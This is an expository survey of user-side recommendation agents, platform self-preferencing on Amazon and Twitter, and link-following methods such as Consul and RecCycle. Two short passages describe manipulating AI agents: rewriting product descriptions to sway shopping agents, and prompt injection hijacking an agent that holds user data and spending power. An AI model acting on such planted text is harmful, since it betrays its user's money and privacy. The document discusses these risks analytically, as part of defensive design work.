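# User-side recommendation agents and whether they can resist platform bias

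## What a user-side recommendation agent is

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a person sees from a collection too large to look through. Online shops, social networks and streaming sites all run one, and the platform, the company that holds the items, normally sets its objectives. A user-side recommendation agent is separate software that sits between the user and the platform. It selects or orders recommendations according to the user's instructions rather than the platform's objectives. Most recent designs use a large language model, so the user can give instructions in ordinary sentences.

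People want a user-side recommendation agent because a platform's goals can differ from a user's. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, gives the example of a video site that ranks videos by expected watch time and ends up serving one after another that drags out its conclusion. How much an agent can do about this depends on the stage at which the platform's interests influence the recommendations.

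### From a search to a page of results

In March 2026 Amazon described to the European Union how its search works. Amalytix, a company that sells keyword-tracking software to Amazon sellers, explained that description using the example search "stainless steel garlic press". Amazon first collects the products that best match what the customer seems to mean, comparing both words and meanings. It excludes any press that has no buyable offer or no place in the category tree. Ranking models then score each match based on factors such as past purchases, price and the product's description, and the scores determine the order of the results.

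Other large recommenders follow much the same plan, with or without a search box. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for developers, lists the steps as candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. It says YouTube's candidate generator cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. Later steps can't recommend an item outside this candidate set, however good the item is.

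On a social network the score is usually a weighted sum, with weights the platform picks. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, list its terms as predictions of engagement (clicks, likes and so on), signals of quality from user surveys, and the output of classifiers that check posts against the platform's policies. Re-ranking then changes the order of the list to serve secondary goals, such as variety from one item to the next or a fair share of exposure for producers.

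Finally, Amazon displays the garlic presses with photographs, prices, star ratings and perhaps a badge. When several sellers offer the same press, Amazon highlights one of the offers. Two shoppers may see different pages, because an item's position also depends on location, customer account and device.

### Four places where the platform can favour an item

A platform-favoured item is one that the platform shows more prominently than its value to the user warrants, because showing it benefits the platform. If Amazon wanted to sell more of its own garlic press, for example, it could leave rival presses out of the results, rank its own higher, use labels and layout to draw attention to it, or change the text shown with each item. Amazon denies favouring its own products, and told the EU that its matching and ranking ignore whether a product is an Amazon brand.

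Leaving rivals out is the easiest of these to overlook, since the shopper sees no gap on the page. The best evidence that it matters comes from *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), which tracked the first three pages of results, roughly 150 listings, for 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which brought stricter rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued it. In October Amazon's own brands dropped by about ten positions, adjusted for price, ratings and similar characteristics, while other major brands stayed where they were. Only about a quarter of the drop came from the same products moving down the list. The rest came from changes in which Amazon products appeared at all, as the share of its available own-brand products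 that appeared fell from nearly 55 percent to roughly 45 percent.

Waldfogel measures a change, so the study cannot show how much favour there was before October or whether any remained afterwards. A product missing from the first three pages may also have been on page four, but an agent that reads only three pages would miss it either way. Sato (2021) points out in *Private Recommender Systems* that reordering the list will not help either, because if a platform's short list contains only one kind of item, no new order can add another kind.

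The order in which a platform lists products can sway an agent as well as a person, even when every rival product is shown. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents built on language models in a mock shop that displayed eight products in random positions. All three models they analysed for position favoured the top row.

Labels include "Sponsored" tags and endorsement badges such as Amazon's "Overall Pick". Layout is how much room and emphasis an item gets. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), a filing under the EU's Digital Markets Act, describes two ways Amazon responds to high prices. When a reputable store sells a product for less, Amazon does not highlight the more expensive offer, though shoppers can still buy it. When a price is "egregiously high", Amazon hides the offer. Amazon presents both measures as protection for customers,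 and shoppers may well welcome them. Both apply the same kind of judgement about price, but the first changes the layout and the second leaves the offer out. An agent that sees only the finished page cannot tell that either has happened.

The law may also come to treat layout differently from order. Crofts (2026) reports in *Amazon warns EU against extending gatekeeper rules to ‘store design’* that an Amazon executive objected to extending the EU's rules on search ranking to how Amazon manages its storefront.

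The remaining input is text, which includes titles, descriptions, and whatever a platform's own software writes about an item. Sellers write much of it, and the platform decides what appears on the page. A human shopper can look at the photograph and skip the text, but an agent that works from a plain list of product data has little else to go on, so the wording affects its choice more. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to attract shopping agents, and in a quarter of their experiments a single rewrite significantly raised that product's share of purchases. Sellers stood to gain in those experiments, but a platform that sells its own brands could use the same method.

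### Three things that are easily confused with it

An agent is user-side if its operator runs it to meet the user's objectives, whether or not it has a chat window or a friendly name. Some closely related systems don't meet this definition.

One is the platform assistant, which the platform runs. Amazon's Rufus, called Alexa for Shopping in the United States since May 2026, takes requests in plain language. According to Amalytix, Amazon says the assistant's product recommendations use the same matching and ranking as the search box. A shopper who asks it for a sturdy garlic press is therefore using a new interface to the same set of candidates. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that a system can "sound user-controlled" while somebody else controls the candidates and the evidence.

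*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls preference controls, such as a "less of this" button, indirect interventions. The platform's model treats each press as one more signal, and the user can neither inspect the model nor correct it directly. Some experimental recommenders go further and let people edit a written summary of their tastes. Sato distinguishes these steerable recommenders from user-side ones by who has to build them. A platform must choose to offer a steerable recommender, whereas a user can set up a user-side one even on a platform that doesn't.

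Language-model agents that simulate users are the hardest to distinguish from user-side agents by how they work. They too hold a description of a person and choose items as that person might, but they do it so that a company can test or improve its own product. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers shopped with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to evaluate it. An agent and a human participant chose the same product in only 1.3 percent of cases, though two people might also seldom agree in a catalogue as large as Amazon's. The simulated customers' accounts of Rufus were more uniformly positive than people's, which is better evidence that the simulation was inaccurate. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) examines a similar use in market research, where models that can read images stand in for shoppers in front of a shelf. In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025)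 contrast their own design with simulators of this kind, which they say mainly serve the platform's performance and leave the user as exposed as before.

Yuan and colleagues would define the term more strictly, requiring that the user can see which sources the agent consulted, change what it discloses to each, correct which sources it trusts, and override its policies. These are sensible requirements for a product, but as a definition they would exclude nearly everything researchers have built so far, including the agent of Xu and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the closest precursor. Under the looser definition, an agent can act for the user and still return a list full of items the platform favours.

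### Ranking from text, and what people say they want

Until recently, an outsider could hardly build a good recommender, because conventional systems need records of user interactions that only the platform has. Lazar and colleagues explain that such a system works out what an item is like from how large numbers of people interact with it, and what a user is like by comparing that user's record with everyone else's. It can recommend a garlic press without representing that the press crushes garlic.

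The agent can instead use a language model, which needs no live feed of anyone's behaviour. The agent gives the model the user's request, some notes on the user's tastes (the profile), and the text that describes each candidate. The model returns a score for each item or a new order. It can do this because it has learned from a huge amount of writing, including discussions of hinges that snap and presses that are hard to clean. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, compares conventional recommenders to vampires, which need the blood of the living, and language models to engines that burn fossil fuel. Language models still rely on other people's data, but in the form of old text.

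An agent that relies on text can struggle to infer some attributes of an item. Sato's 2026 agent saw only item names, with the release year removed from film titles, and could still usually put together a list with equal numbers of older and newer films. It did less well at balancing cheap and expensive household goods, which Sato attributes to the difficulty of guessing a price from a name.

The agent also gives up some of what the platform knows. A shop can know that buyers keep returning a press with a weak hinge, for example, but the product description won't mention it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this trade-off in *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History*. An agent can "rescue" an item that the platform wrongly left out of its top picks, or commit a "harmful override" by dropping one that the platform was right to include. They found that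 even strong commercial models make a fair number of harmful overrides. In their tests, however, the platform's ranking came from models that tried only to predict the user's next choice, with no advertising or house brands to promote. The results therefore show the harm of overriding a platform without commercial bias, and a biased platform would give the agent more to correct.

Another weakness of behaviour logs is that they record clicks, which are an imperfect guide to what people want. Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they happen to notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with better information, more options and enough self-control. Many people complain about outrage online and click on it anyway. Amalytix notes that clothes shoppers often click on expensive designer pieces without buying them.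 Position also affects clicks. A garlic press at the top of the results gets more clicks than one on page three simply because of where it is, and unless the platform corrects for this, it will treat the extra clicks as evidence of popularity.

An agent can instead ask people what they want. Liu and colleagues give examples of requests that people can't express by clicking, such as no emotionally intense content this week, or a quiet hotel near the venue rather than a photogenic one. But a stated preference may not be a considered one, because people have moods as well as long-term goals, and Liu and colleagues leave open which of these an assistant should serve. Testing doesn't yet account for this distinction either. Xia and colleagues, for instance, count a recommendation as correct when it contains the item the person went on to review or play, so an agent that helped someone break a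 habit would score as a failure.

### From middleware to personal agents

Proposals to let someone other than the platform rank content predate language-model agents. The middleware proposal, already under discussion by 2021, would let third-party recommenders sit between platform and user and compete for customers. Lazar and colleagues judge that it has largely stalled, except for custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. Such recommenders needed behavioural data, which platforms refused to share, citing both competition and data-protection law.

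A 2021 paper by the computer scientist Ryoma Sato, which appeared at a conference in 2022, describes a browser add-on that builds a recommender for one user without the platform's consent. The add-on uses only the "related items" lists that the platform already shows and a label for each item.

*RAH! RecSys-Assistant-Human* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced language models to user-side agents with RAH, an assistant that sits between the user and the platform. RAH filters recommendations for books, films and games using what it has learned about the user, and decides which of the user's likes and dislikes to forward to the platform. In one hypothetical example, a patient looks at a book about a treatment. The assistant tells the platform that the user also likes professional medical literature, so that the platform infers that the user is a doctor. It then hides the textbooks that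 the platform recommends as a result.

Xu and colleagues named the arrangement "user-agent-platform" in 2025 and called the agent a shield. Their design, called iAgent, re-ranks the platform's list using free-text instructions and a memory of that one user. Commercial shopping was moving the same way. Allouah and colleagues record that OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025.

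Work in 2026 has taken several directions. Sato lists Bonsai, which builds a social feed from a description in the user's own words, and Alexandria, which reorders a feed by values the user selects. Sato's own new agent searches for items beyond the platform's first list, in shops as well as film and music catalogues. Xia and colleagues add history from other services, so that what a person has played on a Nintendo console can inform recommendations on the games shop Steam. They name Meta's Muse as an example of emerging personal agents. Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram, so whether Muse would count as a user-side agent when sorting posts from either depends on whose objectives Meta runs it to serve.

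## Where a platform's interest departs from the user's

If platforms ranked items only by their value to the user, a user-side agent would have little to correct. But platforms earn money from what they show, and they earn more from some items than from others. A simple score describes the conflict:

platform score = value to the user + λ × the platform's gain from showing the item

λ is the weight the platform gives to its own gain. At λ = 0, the platform ranks items only by their value to the user. Real ranking systems are far more complicated, but the formula is enough to work out when a conflict of interest changes what a user sees and roughly how much worse off it leaves them.

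Suppose a shop stocks two garlic presses. A sturdy one is worth 8 points to the shopper and earns the shop 1 point. The shop's own brand is worth 7 and earns 3. If the shop ranks them by value to the shopper plus λ times its own gain, the sturdy press wins by 8.25 to 7.75 when λ is 0.25, but loses by 10 to 9 when λ is 1. The order flips at λ = 0.5, the difference in value (1) divided by the difference in gain (2).

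The platform's gain affects the ranking only where it differs between items. A shop that earned the same from every press would have no reason to reorder them, however large λ was. When λ is small, a favoured item can overtake only those that are slightly better than it. The shopper then loses little (at most λ times the difference in gain), but the maker of the better press loses the sale.

### What platforms gain, and what restrains them

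A shopping platform may earn a commission on the sale, a fee from an advertiser or a higher margin on its own brand. If the commission rises with the price, the platform has a reason to show more expensive products. Sato describes a shopper who buys an expensive product without noticing a cheaper one that would have met their needs. A platform that runs a feed gains from the time people spend on it and the advertisements they see there.

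Shops come closest to disclosing their ranking formula in advertising. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its advertising auctions. The suit concerns what advertisers pay, but Amazon responded with an unusually detailed account of how it chooses advertisements. Hundreds of thousands may compete for a single search. Amazon discards the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then scores each on its relevance and the advertiser's bid. In 2024, about 92 percent of the Sponsored Products advertisements it selected did not have the highest bid, and the winning bid ranked about 128th on average.

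These numbers are weaker evidence that Amazon puts relevance ahead of money than the company claims. Amazon charges by the click, so it earns nothing from a high bid on an advertisement that nobody clicks. Even a company that cared only about revenue would therefore pass over most of the highest bids.

The fear of losing customers should keep λ small. Sato expects platforms to fix a problem quickly when users start leaving, and otherwise perhaps not at all. This requires users to notice the problem, mind it and have somewhere else to go. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, surveyed shoppers, who overwhelmingly believed Amazon favoured its own products. Most said they would keep shopping there as before even if this were proved. Leaving a social network is harder still, because the user's friends and followers stay behind.

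Regulation can take the place of competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Waldfogel measured a drop in Amazon's own brands after regulators acted in 2023, which suggests that legal pressure can lower λ where pressure from customers does not.

### Audits of Amazon's rankings

Outsiders cannot observe λ, so researchers infer it, usually by comparing the platform's own products with rivals that have similar prices, ratings and delivery times. If the platform's products still rank higher, the researchers treat the remaining difference as favouritism. The weakness of this method is that a platform like Amazon may know things about a product that researchers don't, such as how often buyers return it.

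Audits of this kind have produced conflicting results. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record the search results that a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. The researchers estimated this boost at 30 to 60 percent of the prominence that Amazon gives to sponsored products.

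Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no evidence that Amazon favoured its own offers in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They measured how visible each product was in unsponsored results across the whole marketplace, with about a million daily observations. In one study, they tracked products that several sellers offer and checked whether a product became more visible when Amazon was the default seller. Visibility rose in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, by 4.9 percent. In the other study, they compared Amazon Basics products with close substitutes from other sellers and found that the Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible.

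Both findings could be right. The 2023 audit by Farronato and colleagues covered a small set of search terms, and Amazon could favour its own brands in some searches even if they do poorly across the whole site. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used anonymous searches, so they could not detect favouritism in personalised results.

A platform may favor its own products mainly through sponsored recommendations. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined the related items that Amazon recommends on product pages. Amazon's private-label products received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in ordinary ones, though these averages rest on only 17 private-label products among the 5,352 audited. An agent that ignored sponsored slots would still remove most of this advantage, without needing to know which brands Amazon owns.

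None of these audits shows whether shoppers end up worse off. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. They recruited American adults who shopped often on Amazon and had them install a browser extension. The extension hid every Amazon brand for one group, hid products at random for another, and left the site unchanged for a control group. Participants first chose products from set categories, such as batteries and paper towels, and the researchers then tracked their browsing for eight weeks.

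People who could not see Amazon's brands bought similar products from other brands. These products had similar prices, star ratings and delivery speeds, but far fewer reviews. The shoppers did not search harder or spend more time on other retailers' sites, which fits what shoppers told Jürgensmeier and Skiera.

The researchers then used these choices to build a model of demand and estimate consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond the price they pay. Removing Amazon's brands lowered consumer surplus by 5.5 percent. Moving the brands down to the positions their characteristics would justify also lowered it slightly. A sizeable minority of shoppers like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

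An agent that pushed all house brands down would have made these shoppers slightly worse off on average. An agent that knows whether its user likes Amazon Basics should do better, but that gain would come from knowing the user's tastes and have little to do with undoing favouritism. The estimates cover only the short run and frequent Amazon shoppers who use a computer, and they depend on the demand model. Fradkin joined Amazon as an employee in August 2025, after the work was complete, according to the paper's disclosure.

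### Competition cases that turn on ranking

Courts and regulators, unlike economists, ask whether a dominant platform treats its rivals fairly. In the most recent decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search breaks the Digital Markets Act by ranking services of its parent company, Alphabet, more favourably than rival services, including in comparison shopping and the booking of flights, trains and lodging. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reports that Google's fine also covers restrictions on developers in its app store, so only part of it is for ranking.

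In the US, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging, among other things, that the company biased its search results towards its own products over ones it knew to be better. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2024), planned to hold the trial in October 2026. The trial is now due to start on 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes the two sides still arguing in October 2026 over whether to keep that date. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* on 30 November that both had filed their final pretrial answers and that the date stood.

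The verdict in the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon may include little about ranking. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) describes the claims as concerning Amazon's pricing policies, and Amazon could win or lose on those policies alone.

### What people say they want from a feed

For feeds, the most direct evidence comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements, shuffled the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted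 to see tweets like it.

Overall, people rated Twitter's selection very slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets Twitter chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the other political side.

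Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that engagement ranking keeps people on the site longer than a chronological feed does. So the company gained more of users' time, while users got almost nothing more of what they said they valued. This gap doesn't justify abolishing ranking, because the chronological feed did slightly worse on tweets as a whole.

The researchers then tried a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person had rated highest of the twenty or so. Its tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. An agent that faithfully follows its user's wishes could easily do the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply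 without the extra tilt towards the user's own side, so the problem looks fixable if the designer thinks of it.

Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also captured only one point in 2023, and people may report slightly more high-minded preferences in a survey than they act on when scrolling.

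It's hard to say how much of this gap is due to λ, because engagement is both a source of advertising revenue and the platform's main evidence of what people like. A company chasing revenue and a company trying to please its users could both end up promoting the same angry tweets.

### Bias that nobody intends

The formula assumes that the platform knows an item's value to the user. In practice the platform only estimates that value, and the estimate can be consistently too high or too low even when λ is zero.

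Popularity is the usual example. Amazon says that in its early years, its search favoured products with many reviews and high rates of clicks and purchases. Established products had the most of all of these, so they stayed on top and kept newer, sometimes more helpful ones out of view, whether or not anyone profited from this. People who searched for a phone cable saw cables that had sold well for years, but not the portable chargers that many of them would turn out to want.

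Amazon's remedy for the dominance of old best-sellers was to sell advertising, which let the makers of new products pay to be seen. This account serves the company's interests, but if it's even partly true, it complicates an agent's job. Deleting the sponsored results removes a commercial influence, but it may also let the old best-sellers dominate the page again.

Shared training data can favor some users, as well as some products, even when the platform aims only for accuracy. Someone who clicks and buys constantly gives a conventional recommender more to compare with other people's records, and also supplies more of the data from which it learns about everyone. An occasional visitor gets less accurate recommendations, based largely on other people's habits.

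Waldfogel's study shows how researchers can tell whether products rank highly because the platform favours them or because they are popular. Popularity alone would not explain why Amazon's brands fell in its search rankings when legal pressure rose, while other major brands did not.

An agent may reduce platform bias but not popularity bias, or the reverse. If it removes advertisements and then sorts by number of reviews, it reduces the platform's influence but still favors products that already sell well. If its user asks for lesser-known products, it may demote best-sellers but promote an obscure house brand. The designer has to decide which bias the agent is meant to correct, and test for each separately.

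### The case for replacing platform recommenders

Lazar and colleagues argue that a platform with λ at zero and perfect estimates would still be open to objection. They make four criticisms of today's recommenders, none of which depends on the platform favouring its own products.

Recommenders face the charge of mass surveillance because they depend on logs of everyone's behaviour. Disguising individual records protects each person's privacy to some extent, but the company still learns a great deal about everyone, and people still know that someone is watching.

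Surveillance on this scale helps concentrate power. More users produce more data, which improves the recommendations, which attracts more users. As a result, a few companies, some of them controlled by a single billionaire, direct the attention of billions of people.

Lazar and colleagues also criticise recommenders for relying too narrowly on behaviour, both because people click on things they wish they hadn't and because clicks can't express some values. Someone may care about healthy democratic debate, for instance, but can't show the system this by liking a post.

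Finally, they argue that recommenders weaken people's control over their own attention. The systems learn from pauses and taps that people make with little thought, and only a small minority of users ever use the settings. Lazar and colleagues also see a social harm, because someone who thinks an algorithm has been steering another person may attribute their disagreement to manipulation and stop listening.

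Their alternative is an agent built on a language model, and they concede that it faces four technical hurdles:

- **Finding candidates.** Searching everything efficiently seems to require a central index, and whoever runs the index gains power. Lazar and colleagues suggest that small local models could draw up a rough shortlist for a stronger model to refine. Even if one central index proved necessary, it would not need to do everything else a platform does.
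- **Computing cost.** Language models are less efficient than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades. The authors expect falling costs to close most of the gap.
- **Modelling preferences.** Language models had not yet shown that they could keep a stable picture of one person's values over a long period. On the other hand, profiles in plain language had performed about as well as a standard technique that relies on behaviour logs.
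- **Prompt injection.** This is text planted in a web page or post that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. No language-model system was immune when they wrote in 2025.

Lazar and colleagues call the last threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems too relaxed, because a manipulated feed can show a person the wrong things, but a hijacked agent also holds a detailed description of its user and may be able to spend their money. They are also quick to dismiss the worry about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with, arguing that users can simply ask an agent for variety. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated wishes suggests that many users won't ask for it.

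These criticisms also apply to agents. An agent that knows its user well holds a new store of personal data, and Lazar and colleagues accept that such agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives, depending on who runs them.

### How much harm do recommenders do?

Lazar and colleagues admit that the evidence that recommenders cause the troubles of online life is "mixed". Milli and colleagues cite research which found that viewers of extremist videos on YouTube often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that recommendations led them there step by step. They also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the platforms' ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side over periods of up to three months.

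Experiments like that can miss slower effects. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write angrier posts, which would then fill even a chronological feed. This possibility is a reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence of harm. The case for a user-side agent is stronger when it rests on the more modest claim that people should be able to get the recommendations they ask for.

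Some of a platform's demotions also benefit users. Social networks use their policy classifiers to demote spam and fraud as well as content the networks merely dislike, and Amazon protects shoppers by hiding grossly overpriced offers. In the formula, demotions that protect users are part of the user's value and would remain at λ = 0.

From the outside, though, a post the platform buried because it was a scam can look the same as one it buried because it earned no money. An agent that only reorders the platform's list benefits from any filtering the platform has already done. If it also retrieves items the platform left out, it needs its own way to recognise scams.

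## Getting candidates the platform did not put forward

An agent that only re-orders the platform's list cannot recommend anything better than the best item on that list. Suppose a shop sells three garlic presses and scores each by its value to the user plus λ times the shop's gain, where λ is 0.05.

| Press | Value to the user | Shop's gain | Shop's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
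| Ordinary | 0.80 | 3 | 0.95 |
| House brand | 0.75 | 5 | 1.00 |

The shop shows only the two presses with the highest scores, house brand first. A perfect re-ranker, which has the exact value of each press to this user, would swap them and raise the value of the first result from 0.75 to 0.80. But the sturdy press, worth 0.90, never reaches the agent, so two-thirds of the loss remains.

A re-ranker can move the best item back to the top only if that item is still on the list. In this example, the sturdy press already ranks first when λ is below 0.03. Between 0.03 and about 0.033 it ranks second, and a re-ranker can return it to first place. Above that, the bias puts both rivals ahead of it and it drops off the list, so a re-ranker can no longer recover it.

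An agent needs more candidates to get past this ceiling. It can request a longer list from the platform, follow links between items, reuse pages the user has already opened, or search other sites.

### Asking for a longer list

If the shop showed three presses instead of two, the re-ranker would solve the whole problem. On a real site, an agent can often see more items by opening more pages of results. How many it needs to see depends on how many items the platform ranks above the best one. In a crowded category, a good press might end up on page nine, though when λ is small, the presses ahead of it would be almost as good.

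Xia and colleagues tested agents with a longer list. Their simulated platform ranked 50 items, and the agent chose ten. The 50 always included the item the person went on to review or play. The platform's top ten included that item in 56 percent of cases for films and 41 percent for games on Steam, with toys, groceries and beauty products in between. An agent that received only those ten could not have chosen the item in the remaining cases.

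With all 50 candidates to choose from, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the hit rate to 63 percent for films and 45 percent for games. It rescued the correct item in 11.6 percent of film cases and 13.6 percent of game cases, but dropped it in 4.2 and 9.0 percent respectively. A longer list can help only if the agent recognises the right item, and across the five tests it rescued only about 18 to 26 percent of the items the platform had missed, though all of them were on its list.

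A weaker model given a longer list can rank items worse than the platform does. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, lowered the film hit rate from 56 to 50 percent and did worse than the platform in all five tests. After Xia and colleagues trained it for the task, the model reached 62 percent for films and 48 percent for games, the best result in the games test. The training rewarded the model for placing the correct item high on its list, with extra weight for successful corrections that drew on the person's history from other services. Developers should therefore check that an agent's model beats the platform's own order before giving it a long list to rearrange.

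These tests are easier than real use in one respect, because a real list may not contain the right item, however long it is. A longer list can include items that the platform has demoted, but not items it excluded before scoring. Many lists are also short by design. A panel of related items may show six or ten, with no second page.

### Following the links between items

Those short panels are also useful as links between items. A shop's page for a garlic press may link to a potato ricer, whose page links to other kitchen tools. Sato treats these links as a map, called a recommendation network, in which two items are close if a few links connect them. The platform typically bases the links on the behaviour of many customers, so an agent that reads them gets some of the benefit of that data without access to it.

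*Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (Sato, 2022) draws on earlier mathematical results to show that, with enough items, the links between items reveal nearly everything the platform uses to judge similarity. If the platform gives each item a position in a hidden space and links it to its nearest neighbours, an outsider who collects all the links can reconstruct the positions, except for their overall scale and orientation. Sato tested this on census records, linking each person to others of similar age and investment income, and accurately recovered the layout of both from the links alone. This is also a privacy problem for any site whose "items" are people.

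Full reconstruction is impractical because it requires every page on the site. On the smallest set of films Sato tried, the computation had not finished after a week. Reconstruction also relies on the platform linking each item to the ones nearest it. If a shop inserts its own brands among the links, the map will show those brands as closer to everything else than they are.

Sato's practical methods skip the reconstruction and search the links for items that meet a requirement the user has set. The user divides the items into groups, such as older and newer films, and asks for a minimum number from each. The first two methods date from 2021:

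- **PrivateRank** downloads the entire network. It imagines a visitor who starts at the current item, clicks links at random (more often those near the top of a list) and keeps returning to the start. The items this visitor reaches most often count as the most similar. PrivateRank works down that ranking and adds each item that leaves enough places for the groups still short of their minimum.
- **PrivateWalk** avoids the download by actually taking such a walk, page by page, when the user opens an item. It follows one link from each page and starts again whenever it finds an item to add.

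On the film database IMDb, the page for *Toy Story* recommended only American films. PrivateWalk kept *Toy Story 3*, added *Coco* and *The Incredibles*, and filled the other three places with Japanese animations, including *Spirited Away*.

PrivateWalk is wasteful, since it uses one link per page and repeatedly abandons its progress. Sato's 2022 method, Consul, reads every link on a page before moving on. Suppose the user wants five films from before 1990 and five newer ones. Consul goes down the current film's related items and adds each one to its list, as long as

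films still owed to either group ≤ places left after adding it.

This rule rejects further newer films once the list has five. If places are still empty, Consul opens the first related film and repeats the process there, going deeper until the list is full and backing up at dead ends. If it reaches its page limit, it fills the remaining places with random films from the groups that still need them.

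Sato proves that Consul always meets the user's minimum if enough items exist to meet it. Sato also proves that Consul, unlike PrivateRank, never needs the whole network and that, unlike PrivateWalk, it returns exactly the platform's list when the user sets no minimum.

The third property guarantees that the method loses no accuracy when it has nothing to correct, but it is a weakness for someone worried about platform bias. Consul takes the platform's order as its measure of relevance and departs from it only to fill a quota. If the house brand is first and no quota excludes it, it stays first. A user could set a quota for products that are not the shop's own, which would bring in the sturdy press from the example. But the user would need to know which brands the shop owns, and the quota would apply even when an own-brand product is the better buy.

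Sato also asked crowd workers to compare Consul with an ordinary recommender on 100 popular films. Each worker saw two lists of six films side by side, without knowing which method produced each. They found Consul's lists clearly more varied in release date and about as relevant, or slightly less so. For *Terminator 2*, the ordinary list included *Jurassic Park*, *Men in Black* and *The Fugitive*. Consul replaced those three with *Alien*, *Star Wars* and *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*.

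### Reusing pages the user has already seen

Each page an agent opens takes time and puts a load on the platform's servers. Sato warns that opening too many may exceed the platform's limits or look like an attack meant to overwhelm the site. The platform may also charge for each automated request.

*Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (Sato, 2024) introduces RecCycle, a method that removes this overhead. As the user browses normally, a browser add-on saves the related items on every page, including those the user never scrolls down to. Consul then searches the saved lists instead of opening new pages. When it reaches an item whose page the user has never visited, it goes back and tries another path.

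The table compares the methods on two of Sato's tests. In the film test, each list of ten had to contain five films from before 1990. In the Amazon test, which used household goods, half of each list had to be products with fewer than 50 recorded interactions. Recall is the share of held-out choices that appeared in the ten, and page accesses include the page the user was already on. The "full access" method uses the platform's similarity scores, which no outsider could see. The figures come from the 2024 paper, which corrects a scoring error in the 2022 one.

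| Method | Film recall | Film page accesses | Amazon recall | Amazon page accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0.100 | – | 0.048 | – |
| PrivateRank | 0.098 | 1,682 | 0.049 | 1,171 |
| PrivateWalk | 0.081 | 283.3 | 0.038 | 112.9 |
| Consul | 0.102 | 31.3 | 0.049 | 6.2 |
| RecCycle | 0.102 | 1 | 0.049 | 1 |

Recall is low throughout because each method had to find one particular item in an entire catalogue, so the comparison between rows is more informative. Given the same requirement, Consul and RecCycle did as well as a method with full access to the platform's scores. An outsider can therefore follow the links and do almost as well without the underlying data, at least when the platform has not manipulated the links.

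The result for RecCycle depends on what the user has seen. Sato had no browsing records for these tests, so a simulated user followed 100 links at random. This fills the store with items that are close together on the map. Shorter histories reduced accuracy by only a few percent. But someone who reaches each product through a search engine might have a much patchier store.

A test on X shows that choosing from a limited store of candidates can make recommendations less relevant. The page for Tom Hanks recommended six men, and Sato asked for three men and three women. Consul opened four pages and found the actresses Julia Louis-Dreyfus, Christina Applegate and Anna Kendrick. RecCycle opened no extra pages and returned Rihanna, Lady Gaga and Katy Perry. Sato counts all three as related to Hanks, but they are far better known as singers. One page is weak evidence, but this sort of error is to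 be expected when a method can choose only from what the user has already come across.

Saved lists also go out of date. A film's release year doesn't change, but a garlic press may sell out or double in price within a month. An agent that reuses old pages for shopping should reopen the pages of its final few choices before it shows them. This takes a few page loads, still far fewer than a fresh search with PrivateWalk.

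### Letting a language model choose where to look

All of these methods need a label for every item, such as its release date or the number of reviews. Sites don't always show one, and for the first test on Twitter, in 2021, Sato labelled the accounts by hand. The methods also search mechanically. If a user wants a horror film and every film on the page is an action film, Consul opens the first one without judging which is most likely to lead to a horror film.

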